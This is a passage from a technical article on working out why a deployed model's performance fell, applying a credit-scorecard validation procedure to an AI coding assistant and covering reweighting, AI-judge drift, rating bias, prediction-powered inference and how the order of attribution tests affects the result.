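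D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, worked out how demanding the overlap assumption becomes. They study strict overlap, which requires every case's probability of belonging to one group to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. (This η is a bound, unlike the share in Wang's formula.) For two periods of equal size and p independent features with a standard deviation of 1, their result limits the average difference between the periods' means:

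average difference ≤ √[1/(η(1 − η)) − 4] / √p

With η = 0.1, which keeps every importance weight between 1/9 and 9, the limit is 0.84 standard deviations for 10 features and 0.096 for 768. The shift of 0.1 in the example above exceeds the limit for 768 features. As the number of features grows, strict overlap requires the two periods to be nearly identical on the average feature.

The limit doesn't necessarily tighten when the features are strongly correlated, for example because a few underlying factors drive them all. The features of real text embeddings are correlated, so 768 of them usually carry less information about the period than 768 independent features, which are close to the worst case.

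Reweighting can work with hundreds of features when only a few of them have changed much. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reweighted US census records between groups of different ages, using data with 818 encoded features. One set of weights had a maximum of 4.7 and kept 74.5% of the sample's value. With those weights, the largest difference in any feature's mean fell from 0.558 standard deviations but was still 0.156.

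### Tests on language-model inputs

Real prompts change a great deal. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured similarity with MAUVE, a score that approaches 0 as two sets of text become more different. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different times and 0.05 between prompts from different places. An AI company that expands into a new country may therefore find that the prompts it receives there overlap little with its old ones.

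In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested importance weights on AI judges that state the probability that an answer is correct. They fitted a correction to these probabilities on one task, such as school mathematics, and applied it to another, such as summarisation. In an artificial test with a known shift, weighting reduced the average squared error from 0.324 to 0.256, close to the 0.257 achieved with the true weights. On the real tasks, the error was 0.362 with or without weighting.

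The domain classifier separated the real tasks almost perfectly, with a median AUC of 1.0. Yet the median n_eff was 23.9 out of 24, which would normally indicate healthy weights. The classifier probably gave every old item a similarly tiny chance of belonging to the new task. After Afrin and Shihab capped the largest weights and rescaled them all to average 1, the weights were nearly equal and corrected almost nothing. This is an extreme case, because the samples were very small and two different tasks overlap less than traffic to the same product would from one month to the next.

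*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found the same failure in models that flag harmful prompts. For three of four such models, the domain classifier separated old and new prompts perfectly, and every weight fell to the minimum Leong allowed. The prompts were unusually easy to separate because the new ones were mostly harmful and the old ones benign. Leong also measured coverage, the share of cases in which the method's set of plausible labels includes the right one. When the prompts had changed over time, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage by 33 percentage points for one model and 20.5 for another. Leong did not repeat this measurement for other kinds of change.

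A more encouraging result comes from *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), which compares language models on sets of test questions. The researchers compressed each question's embedding to six numbers, then reweighted clinical-knowledge questions to resemble college-medicine questions. The resulting comparisons between models closely matched those from the real college-medicine questions. However, these two subjects are closely related, and another pair of topics in the study overlapped much less.

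When the weights become nearly equal, reweighting barely changes the benchmark. The benchmark also stayed the same in Wang's second simulation, but there the inputs had not changed. A validator who looks only at the reweighted KS would send both cases to step 4 and blame the model. The classifier's AUC on held-out data and the effective sample size help distinguish the two cases.

| Classifier AUC | Effective sample size | Likely meaning |
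|---|---|---|
| Near 0.5 | Near the full sample | The measured inputs have barely changed |
| Moderately above 0.5 | Somewhat reduced | Reweighting is probably usable |
| Near 1 | Very small | A handful of old cases determine the benchmark |
| Near 1 | Near the full sample | The weights have collapsed and correct nothing |

Even well-behaved weights correct only for what the embedding records. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two kinds of missing information. Some of it was never in the text, such as who wrote the request. The rest was in the text, but the conversion to numbers lost it. They derive a limit on the resulting error:

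|bias| ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

σ is the typical size of the variation in outcomes that the recorded features do not explain, and ν² is the average squared weight. C_Y² is the share of that unexplained variation which the missing information would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which it would raise the average squared weight. ρ measures how closely the two effects are related and is at most 1.

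For the coding assistant with its two request types, σ is about 0.37 and ν about 1.09. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 5% and ρ is 1, the benchmark could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points. In the 768-feature example, ν is about 47, and under the same assumptions the error could reach about 85 points. So when the weights leave few effective cases, missing information can also cause a larger error in the benchmark. Nobody can measure C_Y and C_D directly, so the company has to choose plausible values, for instance by checking how much the recorded features matter.

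### Remedies for poor overlap

Using fewer features improves overlap but leaves any relevant change in the discarded features uncorrected. Principal component analysis, the usual way to compress embeddings, keeps the directions in which the texts vary most, which may have little to do with whether the assistant succeeds.

An experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that changing a model's features can shift most of the measured loss from changed inputs to a changed relation. They compared two classifiers of satellite images, trained on pictures from before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. With ordinary training, 7.4 points of the loss came from changed inputs and almost none from a changed relation. The other classifier was trained to produce features that barely differed between the periods. It lost about as much accuracy overall, but only 1.7 points came from changed inputs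 and 5.3 from a changed relation.

A company should therefore remove features that reveal the period but don't affect the outcome. A date in a prompt lets the classifier identify the period, yet a request dated November is no harder than one dated May. The name of a newly released software library also identifies the period, but the company should keep it because the assistant may not know the library.

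D'Amour and colleagues describe another option, comparing cases on a prognostic score, which is a summary of the features that predicts the outcome. The company could train a model on old requests to predict each request's chance of success, then match the two periods on that single number. This often requires less overlap than matching on every feature. But the score has to capture everything that affects success, and the model's predictions for unfamiliar requests may be poor.

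Coarser groups are easier to understand. *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2023) describes Mandoline, a system in which users group the data by the characteristics they expect to shift and then reweight the groups. An AI company might group requests by programming language, length and number of attached files. This amounts to step 2 with more segments, and it still misses changes within each group.

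A company can also make the weights more even by raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026), an astronomy paper, uses a power of about 0.36 to keep the effective sample size at 30% of the test set. In the 768-feature example, that power would raise the effective sample size of 10,000 old cases from 5 to about 3,700. But the reweighted data would move only 36% of the way to the current inputs, and the company would wrongly attribute the effect of the remaining shift to the model.

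Trimming discards the cases that have no close counterpart in the other period. If the company in the 768-feature example keeps only requests with a 10% to 90% probability of being current, the effective sample size rises from 5 to about 830, but only 26% of current requests remain. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of all requests left after trimming cannot exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by the lower cut-off. If a classifier identifies the period correctly 99% of the time, the same cut-offs leave at most 0.01/0.1, or 10%.

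Trimming also limits the result to the requests that remain, so the company should report the share of current traffic it could not compare. Suppose 20% of the coding assistant's current requests have no earlier counterpart, and it succeeds on 39% of these and 74% of the rest, or 67% overall. If reweighting the old data gives a benchmark of 76% for the comparable requests, the company can say that performance on four-fifths of its traffic fell by 2 points.

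Reweighting gives a much less precise benchmark for all traffic. The old system might have succeeded on none of the new requests or on all of them, so the full benchmark could be anywhere from 0.8 × 76 = 60.8% to 60.8 + 20 = 80.8%. The current 67% could therefore be anything from a 6-point improvement to a 14-point decline. More old data would not narrow this range, but running the old system on the new requests would.

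## What the unexplained remainder contains

If KS is still too far below the benchmark after both reweightings, the validator attributes the remaining drop to the model in step 4. Wang names three possible sources of the deterioration. The relation between borrowers' attributes and default may have changed, the scores may rank borrowers less well than before, or the scorecard may lack a pattern that now matters, such as an interaction between two attributes. Step 4 includes no calculation to distinguish among them.

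The second source is a symptom of changed borrower behaviour. The points table is fixed, so once the validator has allowed for changed inputs, the ordering can weaken only if borrowers with the same attributes now behave differently. The bank's review of the model then has little evidence to work with, because the validator calculated the gap by subtraction and nobody has observed its cause.

### Errors that collect in the residual gap

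For a score that is an average, such as the coding assistant's success rate, the gap is a sum:

residual gap = real degradation + unrecorded changes in inputs + errors in the weights + data faults + changes in the scoring standard + chance

The company sees only the total, whose terms can have opposite signs. If the assistant gets worse while a new AI judge is more lenient, the two effects may cancel out, so that no breach occurs.

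The unexplained remainder includes several errors from earlier steps. When the importance weights collapse, the effect of changed inputs stays in the remainder. The effect of a new definition of default also stays there, because no reweighting of borrowers can account for it.

Even the layout of a data file can affect a model's score. Insurers often split one policy's record into several rows that cover shorter periods. Brauer and colleagues did this to a French motor insurance portfolio, giving each claim its own one-day row. The total claims, total time insured and fitted pricing model stayed the same, but the model's Gini score fell from 0.289 to 0.277. In the same study, a simulated rise in older drivers' accident risk lowered the score to 0.268, so the layout change caused a fall more than half as large as the change in risk did.

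### A feature nobody recorded

Suppose the coding assistant succeeds on 90% of requests about small codebases and 50% of requests about large ones. The company stores the text of each request but not the size of the codebase. Between the two periods, requests about large codebases rise from 20% to 55% of the total, while the wording of the requests stays much the same.

| | Reference period | Current period |
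|---|---|---|
| Small codebases, share of requests | 80% | 45% |
| Large codebases, share of requests | 20% | 55% |
| Overall success rate | 82% | 68% |

The relative fall is 17%, above the company's 15% threshold. In step 3, the domain classifier cannot distinguish the periods by their text. Its AUC is about 0.5, every weight is about 1, and the effective sample size is close to the full sample. These diagnostics look healthy, but the benchmark stays at 82%, so all 14 points of the fall go to step 4. The company blames the assistant and may reverse its latest release. Reversing it does not help, because the assistant handles each kind of codebase as well as before.

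Write c for the size of the codebase. The chance of success on a request with given text is

P(success | text) = Σ_c P(success | text, c) × P(c | text)

The first factor has not changed, but the second has, so the relation between text and success has changed too. This counts as concept drift if the company records only the text, and as covariate shift if it also records codebase size, because then only the inputs have changed.

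Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a real case of this kind in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. Using Cai and colleagues' decomposition, they attributed 89% of the fall to a change in the relation between the inputs and income.

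To find the people most affected, they then fitted one model to each population, reweighted both to a shared distribution of inputs, and used a shallow decision tree to describe where the two models' predictions differed most. The tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues suspected language, since these jobs need communication skills and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. When they added English proficiency to the inputs, the fall shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

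The same feature did not significantly improve the Californian model in South Dakota, so a company cannot prepare for every shift by recording one more feature. The tree is still useful when the missing feature is unknown. In the Puerto Rican case, adding 250 labelled examples from the group the tree identified improved the models more than adding 250 random ones.

Singh and colleagues propose a more formal search, which tests whether a shift in just a few chosen variables would reproduce the loss of performance in every sizeable subgroup. The method flags those variables if the test does not reject that explanation. With a small sample the test rarely rejects an explanation, so the method may flag many variables unrelated to the loss. It also cannot flag a variable that nobody recorded.

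### How often the relation changes

Liu and colleagues also provide the best-known count of how often a changed relation causes performance to fall. They compared models across US states and other places and found 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, a changed relation accounted for more than half of the fall, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%. The table shows the examples they examined most closely.

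| Trained on → tested on | Prediction | Fall in accuracy | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California → Puerto Rico | Income | 10.3 points | 89% |
| California → South Dakota | Income | 9.9 points | 65% |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 points | 82% |
| New York City → Bogotá | Long taxi ride | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
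| California → Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 points | 60% |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | Income | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers constructed the last pair to have changed inputs. The row above it matters most for monitoring because it compares two periods in one place. A changed relation accounted for only 13% of the fall in that row. Liu and colleagues write that changed inputs were prominent only in their comparisons over time. A bank usually compares this year's borrowers with last year's in the same market, so the 87.2% does not establish that most falls in a deployed model's performance come from a changed relation.

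The figure also includes cases like Puerto Rico, where most of the changed relation would have counted as changed inputs if the data had included one more feature. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features explain why changed relations are so common in tabular data.

Later work has not settled this question for monitoring. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses many more pairs (7,650), but all of them compare places. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare, and reports that performance loss is strongly related to changes in how common each outcome is. Such changes can come from different inputs or from a different relation between inputs and outcomes, so the finding doesn't separate the two.

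None of these studies measured a deployed language model. Liu and colleagues expect strong changes in the relation between input and right answer to be rarer for text and images, because the input usually contains most of what determines the answer. That is plausible for judging whether a review is favourable, but less convincing for a coding assistant, where the right answer may depend on the installed version of a library or on files the user did not attach.

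### Causes of real degradation

In lending, the scorecard stays fixed while the economy and the borrowers change. A validator can get some indication of the cause by checking whether default rates have risen by a similar proportion at every score or the borrowers' ranking has changed. Brauer and colleagues turn this distinction into two tests for insurance prices. The first compares the Gini score with its earlier value to see whether the ranking has weakened. If the ranking holds, the second checks whether predicted claims still match actual ones, overall and within groups of similarly priced customers.

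Brauer and colleagues tried the ranking and calibration tests on simulated changes. When every customer's claim rate rose by 10%, the ranking test missed the change (p = 0.72), but the calibration test detected it (p = 0.004) and traced it to the overall level. An insurer could keep the model and raise all its predictions. When risk rose only among older drivers, the ranking weakened, which calls for a new model. The ranking test missed the mildest version of this change at the usual 5% level (p = 0.20). Brauer and colleagues consider a missed decline worse than an unnecessary review, and suggest that a level as high as 32% may be more appropriate.

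An AI system can get worse in two further ways. The serving stack may change while the weights stay fixed, as in some of the bugs that AI companies have documented. An unchanged system may also start giving wrong answers because the correct ones have changed, for example when developers rename a library function or a new law replaces an old one.

The company can tell these causes apart by regrading a sample of old answers and looking at where and when the new failures occur.

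| Cause | Old answers, graded again today | New failures |
|---|---|---|
| The serving stack changed | Keep their grades | Begin with a release or a change of settings, and may affect only some servers, tools or routes |
| The correct answer changed | Some now fail, and human graders agree | Concentrate on the changed software or fact, and begin on a date outside the company's control |
| The judge or the tests changed | Many get new grades that human graders reject | Appear across topics on the day the grading changed |
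| An unrecorded input changed | Keep their grades | Follow particular users or conditions, and mostly disappear from the gap once the company records the feature |

The grades of old answers stay the same in the first and last rows. Sending stored requests through the live system again distinguishes these two cases, because results on those requests get worse only if the system has changed.

The timing and location of failures are useful only if the company has kept good records. In the NIST report, Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring, since an AI service may run across many servers and tools that each keep their own logs. They also list detecting drift as a barrier. Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how monitoring for drift changes when operators act quickly on what they find. Quick repairs help users, but each one changes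 the system again and makes it harder to tell which change caused which effect.

### Outcomes in lending and substitutes in AI

Everything so far assumes that the score measures the same thing in both periods. Default comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, because the bank defines it in advance and payment records eventually show whether it happened. Its main weaknesses are that the outcome takes a long time to appear and that the bank learns it only for applicants it accepted.

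The second weakness can lower KS on its own. Suppose a bank has 100 defaulters, of whom 60 have low scores, 30 medium and 10 high. Its 1,000 payers split into 100, 300 and 600, so KS is 50. If the bank starts rejecting everyone with a low score, 40 defaulters and 900 payers remain, and KS falls to about 42. The scorecard looks worse because the bank has used it to remove the easiest cases. Step 3 can correct for this, since it gives the old low-scoring borrowers almost no weight, but it can't correct for a loosened policy, because the newly accepted borrowers have no counterparts in the old data.

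An AI company has no payment record to wait for and, as Rao and colleagues found, often lacks good reference answers. It relies instead on AI judges, user ratings, automatic tests, or signs of satisfaction such as whether a programmer keeps the suggested code. Each of these measures can change while the quality of the answers stays the same. Automatic tests may fail after an update to the software they run on, and programmers may keep more code after a redesign makes the "accept" button larger.

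### When the judge changes

A company often rents its AI judge from another company, which may update the model without notice. *Who Drifted* measured how two changes to the judge affected scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of nine criteria. Giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt lowered the average by 0.04 to 0.23 on eight of nine. If the coding assistant's average score were 0.81, a shift of 0.13 would breach the company's 15% threshold even if the assistant had not changed.

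The paper's author, Yitao Li, separates the two explanations with a fixed set of anchors, which are old answers that people have already graded.

1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside 200 human-graded answers.
2. For every five new answers that pass through the system, the current judge scores one anchor again.
3. One sequential test watches the product's scores for a fall. Another watches the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades on the anchors.
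4. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set window after the product test does, the company blames the judge. If only the product test raises an alarm, or the anchor test follows too late, it blames the product.

The anchors and their grades never change, so only a change in the judge can change the gap. With the stricter prompt and a window of 300 answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant responses and in every run on summaries. The method needs enough anchors to detect a change in the judge quickly. In a test with an artificial shift in the judge, Li used only 50 anchors, scored one anchor for every 20 new answers, and shortened the window to 50. The product test usually raised its alarm long before the anchor test, and the method wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on responses and 58 of 60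 on summaries.

When the judge and the product both get worse, the method by design attributes the drop to the judge, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. The company then has to correct the judge and measure the product again before it can rule out real degradation. The human grades can also go out of date. If a library renames a function, an anchor that people once marked correct becomes wrong, and a judge that now marks it wrong will appear to have drifted.

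Anchors also miss errors that a judge makes only on new kinds of answers. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with human graders when users' behaviour, the company's policies or the mix of cases changes. A judge that grades short Python scripts well may be poor at grading large database migrations, and anchors consisting only of Python scripts would not reveal the problem.

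Finding such errors requires people to grade new answers too. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people grade about 300 explanations a week. The sample is weighted towards new catalogue items, where problems are most likely. The service compares the judge's agreement with people against people's agreement with one another, so the judge isn't penalised for cases that humans also find hard. During a large online trial, the judge's agreement stayed within the human range every week. The weekly reviews still revealed repeated faults that didn't show up in the agreement figures, including gaps in the grading rules.

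### Ratings from the users who choose to answer

User ratings come from people, but only from those who decide to give one. A workshop participant warned Rao and colleagues that users tend to dismiss pop-up surveys, and that the few who reply may all be dissatisfied. If q is the share of satisfied users, and a and b are the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who leave a rating, then

share of positive ratings = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

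Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. Only 44% of the ratings will be positive. This bias would do little harm to monitoring if it stayed constant. But if the company makes the complaint button easier to find and 15% of dissatisfied users respond, the share of positive ratings falls to 35%, even though 80% of users are still satisfied.

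Collecting more ratings does not help, because the same bias affects all of them. The company could instead choose users at random and try to get answers from most of them, or have people grade a random sample of conversations.

### Correcting a judge with a small human-graded sample

Human grades are reliable but expensive, while a judge's grades are cheap and may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. The judge grades a large random sample of N answers. People grade a separate random sample of n answers from the same period, and the judge grades those as well. The estimate of the true success rate is

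θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ [y_i − f(x_i)]

Here f is the judge's grade and y the human grade, each 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first average is the success rate on the large sample, as graded by the judge. The second measures the judge's average error on the human-graded sample and corrects for it. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the human-graded answers are a random sample of current traffic.

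Suppose the judge passes 67% of 10,000 current answers from the coding assistant. In a separate sample of 400, people pass 74% and the judge passes 68%. The corrected success rate is 67 + (74 − 68) = 73%. If the same procedure gave 81% in the reference period, when the judge and people agreed on average, the success rate fell by about 8 points. The other 6 points of the apparent 14-point drop came from the judge becoming stricter than people.

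The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n

Suppose that, of the 400 answers sampled in the example, the judge fails 8% that people pass and passes 2% that people fail. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of about 1.6 points. With the 400 human grades alone, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the company would need about 730 human grades to match the corrected estimate.

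The gain depends on how often the judge's grades match people's. If the grades differed on a quarter of the answers, the correction would be so noisy that the company would do better without the judge. A common refinement multiplies the judge's grades by a factor between 0 and 1 in both averages, so that a poor judge has less influence.

*Who Drifted* uses the same idea, with a cheap AI judge on every answer and a stronger, more expensive one on only a sample, to save money. Any change in the stronger judge directly changes the estimate, so the method also needs human-graded anchors. An average over all topics can also hide a decline in one topic. In the paper's experiments, when answers in one topic got mildly worse on a quality the cheap judge could not detect, a test on the overall average missed the decline in every run, while separate tests for each topic detected it.

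### Quality metrics that stay high as accuracy falls

Some companies monitor properties they can measure without knowing the correct answer, such as whether a model's reasoning is coherent or whether the model gives the same reply when asked again. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether these metrics can detect when a model starts to fail in long conversations.

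The first experiment used 48 mathematics problems, each revealed piece by piece over four to nine turns. In one version, the model saw the user's messages and its own earlier replies. In the other, it saw only the user's messages.

| Model | Final success without its own replies | With its own replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.6% | 68.8% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 95.8% | 85.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 6.3% |

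The difference for Llama-4 Scout was not statistically significant.

The second experiment used conversations of 100 turns in which the model had to track changing information, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. A program calculated the correct answer at every turn, and Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations. With the full history, accuracy averaged about 60% over the first five turns and about 10% after turn 20, even in conversations whose questions never became harder. When the model instead received a correct summary of the current state with each question, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 65% and 71%.

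Şenol calculated three metrics that don't require knowing the correct answer. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same question agree, coherence is the absence of contradictions between successive steps of reasoning, and stability is how similarly repeated replies are worded. Only GPT-4o-mini had complete data for all three.

| GPT-4o-mini with full history | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
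|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Stability rose while almost all accuracy disappeared. Consistency fell slowly overall, but rose between turns 6 and 15 as accuracy halved. In a later reanalysis of the first experiment, Şenol switched a stream of sessions from the version without the model's replies to the version with them. Stability then rose for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-4 Scout, and coherence rose for GPT-4o-mini, while accuracy fell. A likely reason is that a model with a wrong stock count in its history can reason coherently from it and repeat the same wrong answer every time.

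The models tested are much weaker than the best current ones, and the tasks were narrow. A newer model, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence of how today's leading systems would perform. The second experiment also doesn't show which part of the history lowered performance, because the summary removed old replies, shortened the text and supplied the correct state all at once.

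The results do identify conversation length as an input that a company could easily leave out of step 3. If users start having longer conversations, success may fall even though each new message looks like the old ones. A company that reweights on the latest message alone would find the drop in its residual gap and attribute it to the model.

Watching accuracy directly is slow when the operator has only one conversation. Şenol derives the smallest drop δ that a simple threshold on average accuracy can detect, using the last W turns of m conversations:

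δ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the drop. The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 80% and the window is 20 turns, one conversation can reveal a drop of about 24 points, six conversations a drop of 10, and eighteen a drop of 5. These figures assume independent turns and a single check, so a monitor that checks after every turn needs a larger drop or more conversations.

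## What the order and the stopping rule can hide

Under the credit framework, the investigation of the coding assistant would end at step 2, because the 10.7% fall that remains after adjusting for the mix of requests is within the 15% threshold. The company would record composition as the cause, even though 8 of the 14 lost points come from worse results on the same kinds of request.

### The case for a fixed order

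Starting with cheap tests, such as resampling its data and recounting its products, can save a bank the expense of rebuilding a scorecard. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine-learning systems, reports that statistical alerts often fail to show whether a shift comes from an internal fault, such as a parsing error, or from an outside change, such as the season. Poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue. Tracing a shift to its source helps engineers avoid needless retraining.

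A fixed order also leaves a record that an auditor can check, with a number and a decision at every step. If the bank sets the tests and thresholds beforehand, people also can't as easily stop at the explanation they prefer. Developers of a new release would rather find that users have changed than that their model is worse, and a team that wants to build a replacement would rather find that the old model has failed. This still leaves some choices open, because the validator chooses the segments and Wang leaves the choice of domain classifier to the practitioner, so the bank should settle these before a breach too.

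These are good reasons to run the tests in a set order and record every result, but weaker reasons to skip the later tests. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) compared ways of explaining changes in Amazon's marketplace metrics. Simple arithmetic took about a second, while a causal analysis of 34 metrics took minutes, or more than ten with confidence intervals. That is too slow for a live dashboard but hardly matters in an investigation that may end in rebuilding the model. An AI company's main expense in this testing is grading answers, and it can use the same graded answers for every test.

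### What the stopping rule lets through

At step 2, the company stops if the remaining fall is no more than 15% of the adjusted benchmark. If that benchmark is 75%, up to 11.25 percentage points of real degradation could pass.

Wang describes a breach that ends here as "largely explained by business-composition change". In the example, the mix accounts for 6 of the 14 points, or 43%. The rule shows only that the rest of the fall would not breach the threshold by itself. The mix effect, which is 7.4% of the original success rate, would not breach it by itself either, so the breach required both causes.

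A company that tested the causes in the opposite order would reach the opposite conclusion. With the new success rates and the old mix, the overall rate would be 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 50 = 73.8%. The remaining fall, from 73.8% to 67%, is 9.2% in relative terms, which is also within the threshold, so the company would stop and record degradation as the cause. When two causes are each too small to breach the threshold alone, a company using this stopping rule will blame whichever one it tests first.

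The benchmark used afterwards can also hide a drop. If the new mix lasts, Wang recommends adjusting the benchmark for it, which gives 75% here and puts the next breach at about 64%. A company that instead made the current period its reference would start from 67%, so its monitoring would no longer show the 8 points already lost, and the next breach would come only at 57%.

The opposite problem arises when the mix of requests becomes easier. The table compares the original example with two others that start from the same reference period, in which 70% of requests were routine and the overall success rate was 81%.

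| | Harder mix | Easier mix | Easier mix, worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests, current share | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Success on routine requests | 84% | 84% | 76% |
| Success on hard requests | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| Overall success | 67.0% | 80.6% | 72.9% |
| Benchmark at the current mix | 75.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Observed fall | 17.3% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Fall after adjustment | 10.7% | 7.4% | 16.2% |
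| Where the investigation ends | Step 2 | Step 1 | Step 1 |

In the middle column, the assistant has got worse on each kind of request by the same amount as in the original example, but the overall rate has barely changed. In the last column, the adjusted fall exceeds the threshold, but the company never calculates it because the observed fall is too small to trigger an investigation. Because the framework adjusts for the mix of requests only after a breach, it can show when a harder mix explains a fall, but it can't detect degradation masked by an easier one.

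Stopping does more harm when a test attributes the drop to the wrong cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, or because a software fault prevents users from being matched to their records and fills in zeros. The inputs look similar in both cases, but only people who really listen less are more likely to leave.

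The researchers simulated both causes, separately and together, and estimated the model's current F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of leavers the model finds). They made the first estimate by assuming that nothing had changed, and the second by reweighting old data as in step 3. For the third, they used optimal transport to match current records to old ones and kept the old outcomes, assuming that only the records had changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

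| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening habits | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records (half of users set to zero) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was very accurate when people had changed. When the records were faulty, it was less accurate than assuming no change, because it gave extra weight to former subscribers who really had stopped listening. A validator who relied on such a benchmark and stopped at step 3 would never look for the fault.

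### Why the order changes the shares

Even if the company completes every test, the size of each cause depends on the order of the calculation.

| Order of calculation | Mix effect | Real degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the mix, then the success rates | 6.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Change the success rates, then the mix | 6.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Average of the two | 6.4 points | 7.6 points |

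The difference of 0.8 points is an interaction between the two changes. Hard requests became more common, and success on them fell by 10 points, compared with 6 for routine requests. The extra 20% of traffic that is now hard therefore adds a loss of 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 points, which neither change would have caused alone. The calculation counts this loss as part of whichever change comes last.

The interaction is small here, but in other cases it can outweigh the separate effects. In *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* (2013), the economist Martin Biewen gives an extreme example from East Germany after reunification in 1990. Unemployment rose sharply, and so did the income gap between people with and without jobs. Adding the later unemployment to the 1990 income structure barely changes the distribution of incomes, because the unemployed were not much poorer then, but adding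 it to the later structure changes the distribution drastically. The analyst's choice of order can therefore determine whether unemployment appears trivial or decisive.

The usual business formula for a rate settles the matter by convention. As Zhou and colleagues set it out, each segment k contributes

share effect = (p_cur − p_ref) × (r_ref − R_ref)

rate effect = (r_cur − r_ref) × p_cur

where p is the segment's share, r its success rate and R_ref the old overall rate. For the coding assistant, the share effects are −1.8 points for routine requests and −4.2 for hard ones, and the rate effects are −3 and −5. The totals are 6 and 8, as in step 2, because the formula also changes the mix before the success rates.

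### Shapley averaging

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Applied to a fall in performance, it treats each possible cause as a member:

share of cause d = average over all orders of [V(earlier causes and d) − V(earlier causes)]

V is how much performance would have changed if only the listed causes had occurred. With two causes there are two orders, which give the 6.4 and 7.6 points in the table. With ten causes there are more than 3.6 million orders, but an analyst needs V for only 1,024 combinations of causes. For larger problems, researchers use approximations.

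Most combinations never happened, so the analyst has to estimate V. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) do this with importance weights in *Why did the Model Fail?*. They start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which others. They use the graph to split the data into separate mechanisms, such as the distribution of patients' ages, or the distribution of their vital signs at a given age. For each mechanism, classifiers estimate how to reweight old cases so that only this mechanism takes its new form. Multiplying the weights for several mechanisms simulates data in which only those mechanisms have changed.

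The method requires the analyst to know the graph and to have data on every variable in it. For example, suppose a model predicts Y as φX, and the average of each variable moves from μ₁ to μ₂. The change could have begun with X, which influences Y, or with Y, which influences X. The model's average squared error rises by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²) in both cases, but the correct attribution is X in the first case and Y in the second. Observational data generally cannot show which case is real.

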